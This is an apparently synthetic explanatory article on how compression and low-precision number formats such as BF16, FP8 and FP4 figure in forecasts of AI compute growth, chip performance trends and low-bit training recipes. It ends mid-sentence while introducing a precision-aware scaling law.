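# Compression and low-precision number formats in forecasts of AI capability growth

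## What compression is and how progress in AI is counted

Compression, in machine learning, covers the methods that let a model train or run with fewer bits, fewer parameters or less memory while it performs nearly as well as before. Developers use it to fit large models onto fewer chips, to answer users more cheaply and to get through a training run faster on the same hardware. Anyone who forecasts AI capabilities has to decide where these savings go in the sums, because they look like faster chips in some respects and like better algorithms in others. (Researchers also use "compression" for a language model's ability to predict text, since a good predictor can encode text in fewer bits, but that is a different sense from shrinking the model.)

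### What a model computes

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and fixed rules for combining them with an input. Text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model predicts the next token over an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters after each batch to improve the predictions. Inference means running the trained model to produce output for users, with the parameters held fixed.

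Most of the work in training and running a model is matrix multiplication. *Neural Network Quantization & Number Formats From First Principles* (Patel, 2024) gives the example of one step in OpenAI's GPT-3, which multiplies a 2,048 by 12,288 matrix by a 12,288 by 49,152 matrix. Each entry of the result needs 12,288 multiplications and about as many additions. The result has about 100 million entries, so this step takes roughly 2.5 trillion operations. Each of these multiplications or additions is a floating-point operation (FLOP), and training compute is usually measured in total FLOP.

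A rule of thumb puts the total computation for training at C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor is 6 because, for each token, every weight takes part in three matrix multiplications, one when the model makes its prediction and two when the training algorithm works out the corrections, and each uses one multiplication and one addition per weight. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which by this rule took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest training runs of 2025 probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to a law-firm blog's summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026 (Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*).

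The FLOP count leaves out how many bits each operation used. Multiplying two 4-bit numbers counts as one FLOP, the same as multiplying two 32-bit numbers, although it needs a far smaller circuit. According to Patel, the work in an integer multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. Much of the difficulty in counting compression comes from leaving out the number of bits.

### How a number format works

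A number format is a way of storing and multiplying numbers. Floating-point formats work like scientific notation in binary, with three groups of bits. One bit holds the sign. The exponent bits set the power of two, and with it the range from the smallest to the largest number the format can hold. The mantissa bits hold the digits, which determine how finely the format can distinguish neighbouring numbers. For ordinary values the rule is

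value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − bias) × 1.mantissa

where the bias is a constant that allows negative powers. To store 3.25 in an 8-bit format with four exponent bits, three mantissa bits and a bias of 7, write it as 1.625 × 2^1. The exponent field then holds 1 + 7 = 8, or 1000 in binary, and the mantissa field holds 101, because 0.625 is a half plus an eighth. With the sign bit in front, the stored number is 0 1000 101.

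The number in a format's name is the total number of bits it uses. FP8 has two layouts, E4M3, with 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits, and E5M2, with 5 exponent bits and 2 mantissa bits. The last column of the table shows the value each format stores for 3.3.

| Format | Sign, exponent, mantissa bits | Largest value | 3.3 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | 3.3, to about seven digits |
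| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | 3.296875 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1, 4, 3 | 448 | 3.25 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 1, 5, 2 | 57,344 | 3.5 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 1, 2, 1 | 6 | 3 |

BF16 is FP32 with most of the mantissa cut off. It keeps the full 8-bit exponent, so it can still represent very large and very small numbers, and *ZipCCL* (2026) describes it as the most common floating-point format in language-model training. FP8 has two layouts because its designers had to trade range against precision. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) recommends E4M3 for weights and activations (the intermediate results inside the network), and E5M2 for gradients (the correction signals of training), which vary more in size. FP4 can represent only 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6.

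A network's numbers rarely fall in such a narrow band, so software multiplies them by a scale factor before converting them and divides by the same factor afterwards. For FP8, one factor per tensor (a whole array of numbers, such as one layer's weights) is often enough. Omitting these factors can increase prediction error. Micikevicius and colleagues converted a 1.3-billion-parameter language model to E4M3 without scale factors for individual tensors. Converting only the inputs to matrix multiplications preserved its quality. When they also converted a further set of internal connections, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 12.59, compared with 10.19 for the BF16 original, and no single choice of exponent bias fixed this.

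Below 8 bits, one scale per tensor is not enough, because a single large value forces a scale at which most of the other values round to zero. Darvish Rouhani, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning*, evaluate an open standard that gives each block of 32 numbers its own scale, always a power of two. If the largest number in a block is 0.05, their conversion rule sets the scale at 2^−7, or about 0.0078. Dividing 0.05 by the scale gives 6.4, which exceeds FP4's maximum, so the stored value is 6 and decodes to 0.047. A neighbour of 0.011 is stored as 1.5 and decodes to 0.0117, and a neighbour of 0.001 becomes zero. NVIDIA's variant, NVFP4, described in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), uses blocks of only 16 numbers. Its scale has mantissa bits, so it is not limited to powers of two, and the largest value in a block lands much closer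 to 6.

The scales take up space too. *MXCode* (2026) calculates the bits per number as the element's bits plus the scale's bits divided by the block size, which gives 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits for MXFP4, the standard 4-bit format, and 4 + 8/16 = 4.5 for NVFP4. Going from BF16 to MXFP4 therefore reduces storage by a factor of 3.8 rather than 4, as *CertiSum* (2026) notes. Low-precision training runs also keep some numbers in higher precision. In NVIDIA's FP4 recipe, the inputs to most matrix multiplications are in FP4, while the master copy of the weights and the optimizer state stay in FP32.

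### Quantization, pruning and distillation

Quantization means storing a model's numbers, or computing with them, in fewer bits. Developers can do it throughout training, or they can round the weights of a finished model, with or without brief further training to recover lost accuracy.

Pruning removes weights, or larger parts of the network, that contribute little to the output. This makes the model smaller or sparser, and it runs faster if the hardware can skip what was removed.

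Distillation trains a small student model on the outputs of a larger teacher. The student often performs better than it would have if trained on the raw data alone, but developers must train the teacher first. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, point out that developers can combine these techniques, for instance by distilling and then quantizing, and that the order matters because each step changes the model that the next one starts from.

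### The scaling law

To express an efficiency gain as a number, forecasters need a link between resources and performance. The usual one is a scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of many training runs. The version that Hoffmann and colleagues proposed after training more than 400 models is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pretraining loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts unseen text, averaged per token. N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the amount that having a finite number of parameters adds to the loss, and B/D^β is the amount that training on a finite amount of text adds. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly they shrink as N and D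 grow.

The published constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read 240 data points off a figure in the original paper, refitted the formula and got a clearly different answer; the original optimizer had stopped too early, and rounding in the printed values made matters worse. Their corrected version is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

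The corrected law gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752, or about 1.974. Doubling the parameters alone would lower the loss by only about 0.017. For a fixed FLOP budget, the law puts the lowest loss at around 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla used.

In the formula, a parameter counts as one parameter whether it takes up 32 bits or 4. Researchers have had to add terms for precision in later versions of the law.

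Even without that complication, the formula is unreliable for long extrapolations. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for alternative constants that fitted four published sets of training runs at least as well as the constants from the standard procedure did. Well beyond the largest run, these fits differed by factors of 14 to 146 in the compute they implied for a given loss. Switching number formats changes arithmetic speed by a factor of perhaps two to six, so an error that large could easily obscure the effect. Comparisons between two runs of similar size, within the range of the data, are much more reliable.

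### Effective compute and the three accounts

Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better software since a reference date. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, explains it as the compute that the older software would have needed for the same result. Suppose that reaching a certain loss took 6 × 10^24 FLOP with the software of the reference date and takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP with current software. The efficiency gain is 3, so a developer who now uses 10^25 FLOP has 3 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute.

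The multiplication assumes that the gain is the same at every scale, which may not be true. In one comparison discussed by Epoch AI, the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Any report of an efficiency gain should therefore state the scale at which it was measured.

Forecasters generally divide progress into three categories: hardware and spending, data, and algorithms. The first is measured as physical compute, which is the number of chips times their peak speed, times utilization, times the length of the run. Utilization is the share of a chip's advertised peak speed, at a stated number format, that a real workload achieves. Data covers the amount and quality of training text. Algorithmic progress is the fall in the FLOP needed for a fixed level of performance,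 but many estimates of it include better data because observers can't separate the two using only a model's compute and scores. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimate this fall with the scaling law above and C ≈ 6ND. Their method has no variable for bits of precision, and they leave out improvements made after pretraining.

How a switch to a lower-precision number format is counted depends on what the developer does with the extra speed. For example, a chip might have a peak of 1,000 trillion operations per second in BF16 and 2,000 trillion in FP8. If a training run achieves 400 trillion in BF16, its utilization is 40 percent. After the switch to FP8 it might achieve 600 trillion, because memory and communication have not sped up along with the arithmetic. The run is then 1.5 times as fast, although utilization has dropped to 30 percent.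 If the developer keeps the cluster busy for the same number of days, physical compute rises by half and the gain is counted under hardware, even though the developer has bought no new chips. If the developer instead trains the same model on the same data, the run uses as many FLOP as before and ends a third sooner. Neither physical nor effective compute changes, and the gain appears only as a lower cost. If the FP8 model were slightly worse, the switch would be counted as a small loss under algorithms.

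Quantization generally reduces the time an operation takes, or the memory needed, without changing the number of operations. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* reports that NVIDIA's newest chips perform FP4 matrix multiplications two to three times as fast as FP8 ones, with about half the memory. Lavie and colleagues make a related point about mixed-precision training, which makes a wider range of model sizes and datasets feasible for a developer without changing what the model learns to do. But the gain is not entirely due to hardware, because training in FP4 also depends on numerical techniques that researchers had to invent. Without them, the fast circuits would be of little use for training.

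The other forms of compression complicate the count in different ways. Pruning can reduce the number of operations, but it is usually applied to a finished model, after the training compute has already been counted. Distillation does reduce the FLOP needed to train a model of a given quality, so it counts as progress in algorithms, or in data if one treats the teacher's outputs as better training text, as Epoch AI does. The teacher's training compute is then counted under a different model.

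### Training efficiency and inference efficiency

Training efficiency describes the resources needed to produce a model of a given quality, and inference efficiency describes the resources needed to run it. Inference needs only one of the three matrix multiplications that training performs for each weight, the one that makes the prediction. A model with N weights therefore uses about 2N FLOP per token, or 140 billion for a model of Chinchilla's size. It must also hold its weights in memory and read them repeatedly as it generates text. Storing 70 billion weights takes 140 gigabytes in BF16 and about 37 in MXFP4. This compression is a large saving for the operator, but it doesn't change the compute used in training.

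Developers can give up some training efficiency to make a model more efficient to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how they train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter so that the models need less compute in use. Under the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, a model with half of Chinchilla's parameters would reach the same loss after about 3.6 trillion tokens. It would take 30 percent more compute to train, but half as much to produce each token. A measure that counts only training compute would make such a model look less efficient than Chinchilla.

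Small number formats also tend to be used for inference before training. Patel says this is because a developer trains a model once but may serve it to millions of customers, so running costs matter a lot, and because some training steps are more sensitive to numerical error. A 4-bit model on the market is therefore weak evidence that anyone trained it in 4 bits. Cheaper inference does make reinforcement learning cheaper, however, because the model generates large amounts of text during that kind of training.

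## Lower-precision number formats and the growth of chip performance

Chip makers publish a separate peak speed for each number format. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) lists NVIDIA's H100, released in 2022, at 67 trillion operations per second in FP32, about 990 trillion in 16-bit formats and about 1,980 trillion in INT8, which stores whole numbers in 8 bits. Estimates of how fast chips improve therefore depend heavily on which format they use and whether they use it throughout.

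### Why fewer bits make a chip faster

A chip has limited area and power, and a small multiplier needs less of both. *Hardware for Deep Learning*, by NVIDIA's chief scientist (Dally, 2023), lists the energy and area needed for basic operations on an older 45-nanometre manufacturing process. Multiplying two 32-bit integers takes 3.1 picojoules and 3,495 square micrometres of silicon, while multiplying two 8-bit integers takes 0.2 picojoules and 282 square micrometres. Using integers a quarter as wide therefore cuts energy by a factor of about 16 and area by a factor of about 12, close to the square rule that Patel gives.

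A floating-point multiplier multiplies the mantissas and adds the exponents, so the mantissa's length determines most of the circuit's size. The mantissa has 24 bits in FP32 and 11 in FP16 (an older 16-bit format with 5 exponent bits and 10 stored mantissa bits), including a leading 1 that neither format stores. If size grows with the square of the mantissa's length, an FP32 multiplier should be about 4.8 times as large as an FP16 one. In Dally's figures, it is 4.7 times as large.

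Using fewer bits saves less on addition than on multiplication, because an adder shrinks only in proportion to the number of bits. A matrix multiplication also adds up thousands of products for each entry, and the running total needs more bits than the inputs do, because otherwise later products would be lost to rounding. According to Patel, an FP8 multiply-and-add circuit takes 40 to 50 percent more area than an INT8 one, largely because floating-point numbers must be aligned before they are added. At 8 bits and below, the adder takes up a growing share of the circuit area, so each further cut in bits saves less than the square rule suggests. In practice, advertised peak performance usually doubles when the number of bits halves.

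Moving data costs far more energy than arithmetic. In Dally's list, reading one 32-bit number from the chip's main memory takes 640 picojoules, about 170 times as much as multiplying two such numbers in FP32. A read of the same size brings in four 8-bit numbers. The H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes per second, which is 1.7 trillion numbers in BF16 or 3.35 trillion in FP8. To stay busy at its peak speed, it has to perform about 590 operations for every number it reads, in either format. If the arithmetic had doubled in speed while the numbers stayed the same size, that requirement would have doubled too. (Training gets less than the full benefit, since some of the numbers it moves stay in higher precision.)

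Memory has also grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. Epoch AI estimated in a 2023 report that memory capacity and bandwidth on AI chips each double about every 4 years, compared with 2.3 years for arithmetic speed. Halving the bits per number doubles how many numbers fit in memory, which is equivalent to about four years of growth in memory capacity.

### What tensor cores add

Some of the speedup that came with small number formats is due to tensor cores. These circuits multiply two small matrices and add up the results in a single instruction, as NVIDIA explains in its description of Blackwell Ultra, a chip released in 2025. NVIDIA introduced tensor cores with the V100 in 2017. Before that, a chip's arithmetic units processed matrices a few numbers at a time.

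Instructions that do more arithmetic are more energy-efficient because a chip spends energy fetching and decoding each instruction and fetching its inputs, regardless of how much arithmetic the instruction does. Dally puts this overhead at about 30 picojoules, which is 20 times the 1.5 picojoules used by a single 16-bit multiply-and-add. A tensor-core instruction uses 110 picojoules for 16-bit arithmetic or 160 for INT8, which reduces the overhead to 22 percent for 16-bit and 16 percent for INT8.

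Epoch AI lists speeds for 16-bit arithmetic with and without tensor cores, so the effects of lower precision and tensor cores can be separated on some chips. The table gives peak speeds in trillions of operations per second.

| Chip | FP32 | FP16 without tensor cores | FP16 with tensor cores | INT8 with tensor cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 16 | 31 | 120 | none listed |
| A100 (2020) | 19 | 78 | 310 | 620 |
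| H100 (2022) | 67 | 130 | 990 | 2,000 |

On the V100, halving the number of bits doubled the speed, and tensor cores then quadrupled it. On the H100, INT8 is about 30 times as fast as FP32. If each halving of the bits is assumed to double the speed, the two halvings from 32 bits to 8 account for a factor of 4 and tensor cores for the remaining 7.5. This split is partly a matter of convention, because NVIDIA can fit so many multipliers into a tensor core only because low-precision multipliers are small. Halving the bits also doesn't always double the speed. On the A100, going from FP32 to FP16 without tensor cores gave a factor of 4.

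### Growth with the format held fixed

According to Epoch AI, the speed of AI chips, measured in 16-bit operations, has grown by 36 percent a year, doubling every 2.3 years. Epoch AI attributes the growth to more transistors, better manufacturing and designs specialized for AI. The trend for 32-bit operations is similar. Epoch AI's dataset covers more than 180 chips and draws mostly on manufacturers' datasheets.

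New number formats and tensor cores added further gains. Epoch AI finds that tensor cores give average gains over plain FP32 of about 6x with TF32 (a 19-bit format they use in place of FP32), 11x with FP16 and 13x with INT8. It says some chips gain more and gives 59x for INT8 on the H100, but that figure is probably twice what it should be. The same page lists the H100 at 2 × 10^15 operations per second in INT8 and 6.7 × 10^13 in FP32, a ratio of 30, and the 2023 report also gives 30. The 59x figure matches NVIDIA's "sparse" rating, which applies only if two of every four weights are zero, so that the chip can skip them.

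The averages are rough as well. The 2023 report, which used 47 chips, gave average speedups of 5x, 8x and 13x for the same three formats, and about 18x for 4-bit integers. The average for each tensor-core format was based on only seven to ten chips. The report also left out chips that were no faster in the smaller format, which is reasonable for measuring what dedicated hardware can do but raises the average.

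Epoch AI says that these improvements account for about half of the overall gain in performance since they were introduced. A short calculation gives the same result. Chips with dedicated support for small formats began to appear around 2016, so take the nine years to 2025:

- growth at a fixed format: 1.36^9 ≈ 16
- growth including the move from FP32 to INT8 on tensor cores: 16 × 13 ≈ 207
- combined annual rate: 207^(1/9) ≈ 1.81

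The two factors multiply, so their shares have to be compared in logarithms. The logarithm of 13 is 48 percent of the logarithm of 207.

This share depends on the length of the period, because the 13x gain occurs once while the 36 percent annual growth compounds. The same 13x would be 63 percent of the total over five years and 36 percent over fifteen. Extending the combined rate of 1.81x a year for another nine years assumes a second 13x gain, even though the newest formats are already down to 4 bits. With no further gain from formats or tensor cores, growth would fall to 1.36x a year, and performance would rise 16x over those nine years rather than 207x.

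The 13x figure also includes the effect of tensor cores, so it doesn't measure the contribution of number formats alone. For NVIDIA's B200 and AMD's MI300X, Epoch AI's table lists the same speed for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic as for 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores. If those entries went into the 16-bit trend, the 36 percent figure also includes some of the gain from tensor cores.

Recent chips fit the pattern fairly well. Between the H100 in September 2022 and Blackwell Ultra in August 2025, 16-bit speed on tensor cores rose from 990 to 2,500 trillion operations per second, a factor of 2.5, or 37 percent a year. NVIDIA reports 80 billion transistors for the H100 and 208 billion for Blackwell Ultra, a factor of 2.6, so at a fixed format the newer chip performs about as many operations per transistor as the older one. If each chip uses its fastest format, FP8 on the H100 and FP4 on Blackwell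 Ultra, the gain is 7.5x. The extra factor of 3 comes from the new format and is again slightly more than half of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

### NVIDIA's account of its thousandfold gain

In the same talk, Dally broke down the growth in the inference speed of NVIDIA's chips, from 3.94 trillion operations per second for the K20X in 2012 to 4,000 trillion for the H100 about a decade later.

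| Source of the gain | Factor | Share in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats (FP32 to FP16 to INT8) | 16 | 40% |
| Complex instructions, including tensor cores | 12.5 | 37% |
| Manufacturing process (28 to 5 nanometres) | 2.5 | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2 | 10% |
| Total | 1,000 | 100% |

In *Heeding Huang's Law*, NVIDIA's written account of the talk, Merritt calls the gain from number formats the largest. That gain, a factor of 16, matches the square rule's prediction for going from 32 bits to 8.

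The factor of 2 for sparsity is a doubtful gain in usable speed, because developers get it only by setting half the weights to zero in the required pattern. Without that factor, the total is 500x, or 1.86x a year over ten years, which is close to the 1.81x calculated from Epoch AI's averages.

The two accounts differ much more on the causes. In Dally's breakdown, formats and instructions together make up 85 percent of the 500x, compared with about half in Epoch AI's. The difference comes from what each counts as ordinary progress. Dally attributes only 2.5x to the manufacturing process and has no entry for larger chips or for adding more arithmetic units of the old kind. Yet in Epoch AI's table, plain FP32 speed rose from 3.9 trillion operations per second on the K20X to 67 trillion on the H100, a 17-fold gain without a change of format or tensor cores. The thousandfold gain can therefore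 be written as 17 × 30 × 2, where 30 is the H100's advantage in INT8 over FP32 and 2 is the gain from sparsity. If sparsity is left out, formats and tensor cores make up 55 percent.

The second way of dividing the gain is more useful for forecasting because it separates the gain that would have occurred at a fixed format from the gain that required a change of format. Dally's version is more informative about engineering because it shows how little of the gain came from smaller transistors alone.

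### How quickly developers adopt a new format

A faster number format speeds up training only once developers use it. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) estimates this delay. The researchers began with 837 notable AI models released between 2008 and 2025 and collected technical reports and public code for them. A script picked out passages containing terms such as "fp16" or "mixed_precision", and the language model GPT-4.1 used them to assign each AI model a training format.

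This worked for 272 of the 837 models (about a third). Among these, FP16 and BF16 each gained some early users within two years, reached half of new models by around year three and became the default within five. FP8 training was just emerging when the study came out in May 2025. The researchers projected that FP8 could become the standard by around 2028 if it followed the same course, and that 4-bit training might come later.

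Mislabelled models are probably not the main problem. The researchers checked the script against 194 hand-labelled entries and found 8 mistakes. They also repeated the analysis on more than 1,500 models, identifying the format for 570 of them, and saw very similar trends.

A bigger concern is that many prominent recent models are missing from the sample because their developers publish few training details. Early adopters of a format tended to be near the frontier, often around or above the 90th percentile of training compute for their year. If that still holds, the largest developers move to FP8 earlier than the sample as a whole, so a forecast of frontier capabilities should assume a shorter delay than the study's curves show.

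The projection also rests on only two earlier transitions, and developers accepted fewer bits in exchange for speed in only one of them. Moving from FP32 to FP16 halved the number of bits and made training faster. BF16, the format adopted in the other transition, has as many bits as FP16 but a wider range, which makes training more stable.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that FP8 is on schedule or early, at least among large developers. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, revised in March 2026, describes FP8 training as "now widely adopted". Epoch AI writes in *AI Chip Sales* that, to its understanding, major AI labs now widely use 8-bit formats for training as well as inference. In June 2026 NVIDIA published a guide to training in its 4-bit format with MaxText, a software library for language models. However, none of these sources counts models, and "widely adopted" could mean well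 under half of them. NVIDIA also sells the chips that make these formats attractive. How soon developers adopt 4-bit training will depend largely on how much it reduces model quality.

The delay affects how a forecaster should use chip specifications. The H100 offered FP8 from 2022, but anyone who credited every H100 with its 8-bit speed from that date would have overstated the peak speed available to a BF16 training run by a factor of 2, possibly for years.

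### Units for counting compute

Totals of computing capacity for a company or country combine chips with different number formats, and the choice of unit can change the result. Epoch AI measures chip sales in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations (FP8 or INT8) by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPU v7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's cumulative stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

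Because the H100-equivalent is tied to 8-bit speed, a total measured in H100-equivalents grows only with the number of chips and their speed at 8 bits. It does not rise when developers switch existing chips from BF16 to FP8, or when a new chip adds FP4. That makes it a good measure of hardware, but converting it into training compute requires an assumption about the number format. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents running for 100 days at 40 percent utilization performs about 6.8 × 10^26 FLOP in FP8. At the same utilization, it performs half as many in BF16 if its chips run half as fast in that format.

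Most chips are twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16 bits, so comparisons between them give the same result at either precision. Google's older TPU v4 is one exception. It is rated at 280 trillion operations per second in both formats, so it counts as 0.28 of an H100 at 16 bits and 0.14 at 8 bits. The 8-bit speed isn't always public. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) assumes that Huawei's Ascend 910C is about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16 bits.

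Peak speed also leaves out memory and the connections between chips, which matter a great deal for inference. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index that includes them. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year by this measure, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6x.

Another measure, total processing performance (TPP), multiplies a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in the number format. The H100's TPP is about 15,800 in both BF16 (990 × 16) and FP8 (1,980 × 8). TPP therefore doesn't increase when a chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long.

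US export controls use this measure. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the entry for advanced chips in the US control list. Exporters must state the total TPP of such chips when they apply for a licence, according to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile from August 2026. The H100 exceeds the TPP thresholds by almost 10 times, according to the think tank IFP. NVIDIA designed another chip, the H20, to stay within the limits. It performs about 150 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 300 trillion at 8 bits, so its TPP is about 2,400 in either case. If the rule counted operations without weighting them by bit length, a chip maker could raise or lower a chip's score by changing which format it supports.

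Weighting by bits also removes most of the effect of format changes from a trend. In these units, Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar rose by about 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. It was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. NVIDIA's GB300, a version of Blackwell Ultra, has about 200 times the performance of the P100 from 2016 at 5.5 times the price. That 200-fold gain is already discounted for smaller number formats, but it still includes the effect of tensor cores and some of the benefit of small formats, since multipliers shrink faster than the number of bits.

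The following comparison of the H100 and Blackwell Ultra shows how much the unit can matter. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second, without sparsity. The INT8 figure for Blackwell Ultra is from Lockwood, who keeps public notes on supercomputer hardware.

| Unit | H100 | Blackwell Ultra | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, without tensor cores | 67 | 80 | 1.2 |
| 16-bit, with tensor cores | 990 | 2,500 | 2.5 |
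| INT8 | 1,980 | 165 | 0.08 |
| Fastest 8-bit format (H100-equivalents) | 1,980 | 5,000 | 2.5 |
| Fastest format of any size | 1,980 (FP8) | 15,000 (FP4) | 7.6 |
| Fastest format × bits | 15,800 | 60,000 | 3.8 |

### Formats compete for space on the chip

The drop in the INT8 row matches NVIDIA's own ratings. The company rates a rack of 72 first-generation Blackwell chips at 720 quadrillion operations per second in both FP8 and INT8. It rates 72 Blackwell Ultra chips at the same speed in FP8 but at only 24 quadrillion in INT8, a thirtieth as much. FP4 speed without sparsity rose by half, from 10 to 15 quadrillion operations per second on each chip.

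Both generations have 208 billion transistors and use the same manufacturing process, so the increase in FP4 performance did not come from a larger or denser chip. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* (2025), NVIDIA sacrificed performance in INT8 and in FP64, a 64-bit format for scientific computing, to achieve it. Lockwood's notes show FP64 performance falling from 37 trillion operations per second on the B200 to 1.2 trillion on the comparable version of Blackwell Ultra. NVIDIA probably removed circuits for formats that its main customers no longer needed and used the space for FP4. The rise in maximum power per chip from 1,200 to 1,400 watts may also have helped.

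A performance gain in one format can therefore come partly at the expense of another. Some of FP4's 3x advantage over FP8 on Blackwell Ultra reflects NVIDIA's decision to favour FP4. The advantage was 2x on the first Blackwell chips, which did not favour FP4 in this way.

The same competition distorts trends measured in a single format. Plain FP32 speed on NVIDIA's leading chips rose only from 67 to 80 trillion operations per second between 2022 and 2025, about 6 percent a year, while 16-bit speed on tensor cores kept growing at 37 percent a year. Judged by INT8 alone, Blackwell Ultra would appear to be a twelfth as fast as the H100. Epoch AI's unit avoids this problem because it can be measured in either FP8 or INT8, but it will similarly understate the speed of new chips if manufacturers start sacrificing 8-bit speed for 4-bit speed.

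## Training models in fewer bits

A chip that multiplies 4-bit numbers four times as fast as 16-bit ones makes training less than four times as efficient, because part of every training step has to stay in more bits and rounding the rest makes the model slightly worse. To convert a format's peak speed into a training gain, a forecaster needs to know how much of the run speeds up and how much extra compute would make up for the lost quality.

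### One training step in 4 bits

Most of a language model's weights are in linear layers, each of which requires three matrix multiplications per training step. The forward pass multiplies activations by weights. The backward pass multiplies the gradients from later layers by the weights to get the gradients for earlier layers, and by the activations to get the gradients for the weights. The recipe in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* rounds both inputs of all three multiplications to 4 bits and produces the results in BF16 or FP32.

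The scaling uses one FP32 factor for the whole tensor and an FP8 scale for each block. Suppose the largest value in a tensor is 10. The tensor's factor is 6 × 448 / 10 = 268.8, because 6 is the largest FP4 value and 448 the largest FP8 value. A block whose largest value is 0.5 needs a scale of 0.5/6, or 0.0833. Multiplying that by 268.8 gives 22.4, which FP8 stores as 22, so the 0.5 decodes to 0.491. Finding the tensor's largest value takes an extra pass through memory, which uses up some of the time saved.

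Activations and gradients are split into blocks of 16 consecutive numbers, and weights into 16 × 16 squares. The square blocks let each weight round to the same value in the forward and backward passes. The backward pass uses the weight matrix with its rows and columns swapped, so runs of 16 would group the weights differently in the two passes, and the same weight could round to two different values. The gradients would then belong to a slightly different network from the one used in the forward pass.

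Gradients also need stochastic rounding. A gradient that scales to 2.25 lies between the FP4 values 2 and 3, and ordinary rounding always turns it into 2. Over many steps, such errors can add up in one direction. Stochastic rounding randomly turns 2.25 into 2 three times out of four and 3 otherwise, so the average is correct. NVIDIA uses it only for gradients, because in the forward pass the noise it adds does more harm than the bias it removes.

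Another technique, the random Hadamard transform, reduces outliers by mixing each group of 16 numbers so that a single large value spreads over all of them. For example, one value of 16 among fifteen zeros becomes sixteen values of 4 or −4, which FP4 can represent well. Applying the same transform to both inputs of a matrix multiplication leaves their product unchanged, apart from rounding. NVIDIA applies the transform only to the multiplication that produces the weight gradients, where it improved the loss.

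The model's embeddings (which turn tokens into numbers), output layer, normalization layers, attention calculation and some of its linear layers remain in BF16 or FP32. In NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter test model, the first two and last eight of 62 blocks used BF16, which came to 16 percent of the linear layers.

### Where training becomes unstable

When NVIDIA quantized every linear layer to FP4, training diverged, meaning the loss started to climb and did not recover. In tests, NVIDIA traced the problem to the last few layers, which need more range and finer steps than FP4 has. It kept 16 percent of the linear layers in BF16, which was cautious, since training also stayed stable with only the last four blocks in higher precision.

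Low precision also causes errors in sums. In BF16, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so adding less than about 0.004 to a weight of 1 leaves it unchanged. A single training update is usually much smaller than that, so the optimizer keeps an FP32 copy of the weights.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a training failure caused by rounding in a 550-billion-parameter NVIDIA model. The model did most of its multiplications in 4 bits, but the failure came from a 16-bit sum. To speed up communication between chips, NVIDIA had begun summing the output layer's gradients in 16-bit BF16 instead of 32-bit FP32. Two auxiliary parts of the model, which predict tokens further ahead, shared that layer and each had a weight of only 0.05 in the training objective. Rounding erased most of their contributions, and the loss diverged at around 8 trillion tokens. NVIDIA went back to an earlier checkpoint,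 restored the FP32 sums and continued training.

### A scaling law with precision in it

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, add precision to the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues by supposing that a model trained in fewer bits behaves like a smaller model trained in full precision. They replace N with an effective parameter count:

N_eff = N × (1 − exp(−P_w/γ_w)) × (1 − exp(−P_a/γ_a)) × (1 − exp(−P_kv/γ_kv))

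The three values of P are the bits used for weights, activations and attention (specifically its stored keys and values). Each γ measures how sensitive that part is to rounding. A factor is 0.63 when P equals γ and 0.95 when P is three times γ, so the first few bits matter most and further ones add little. The rest of the law is unchanged:

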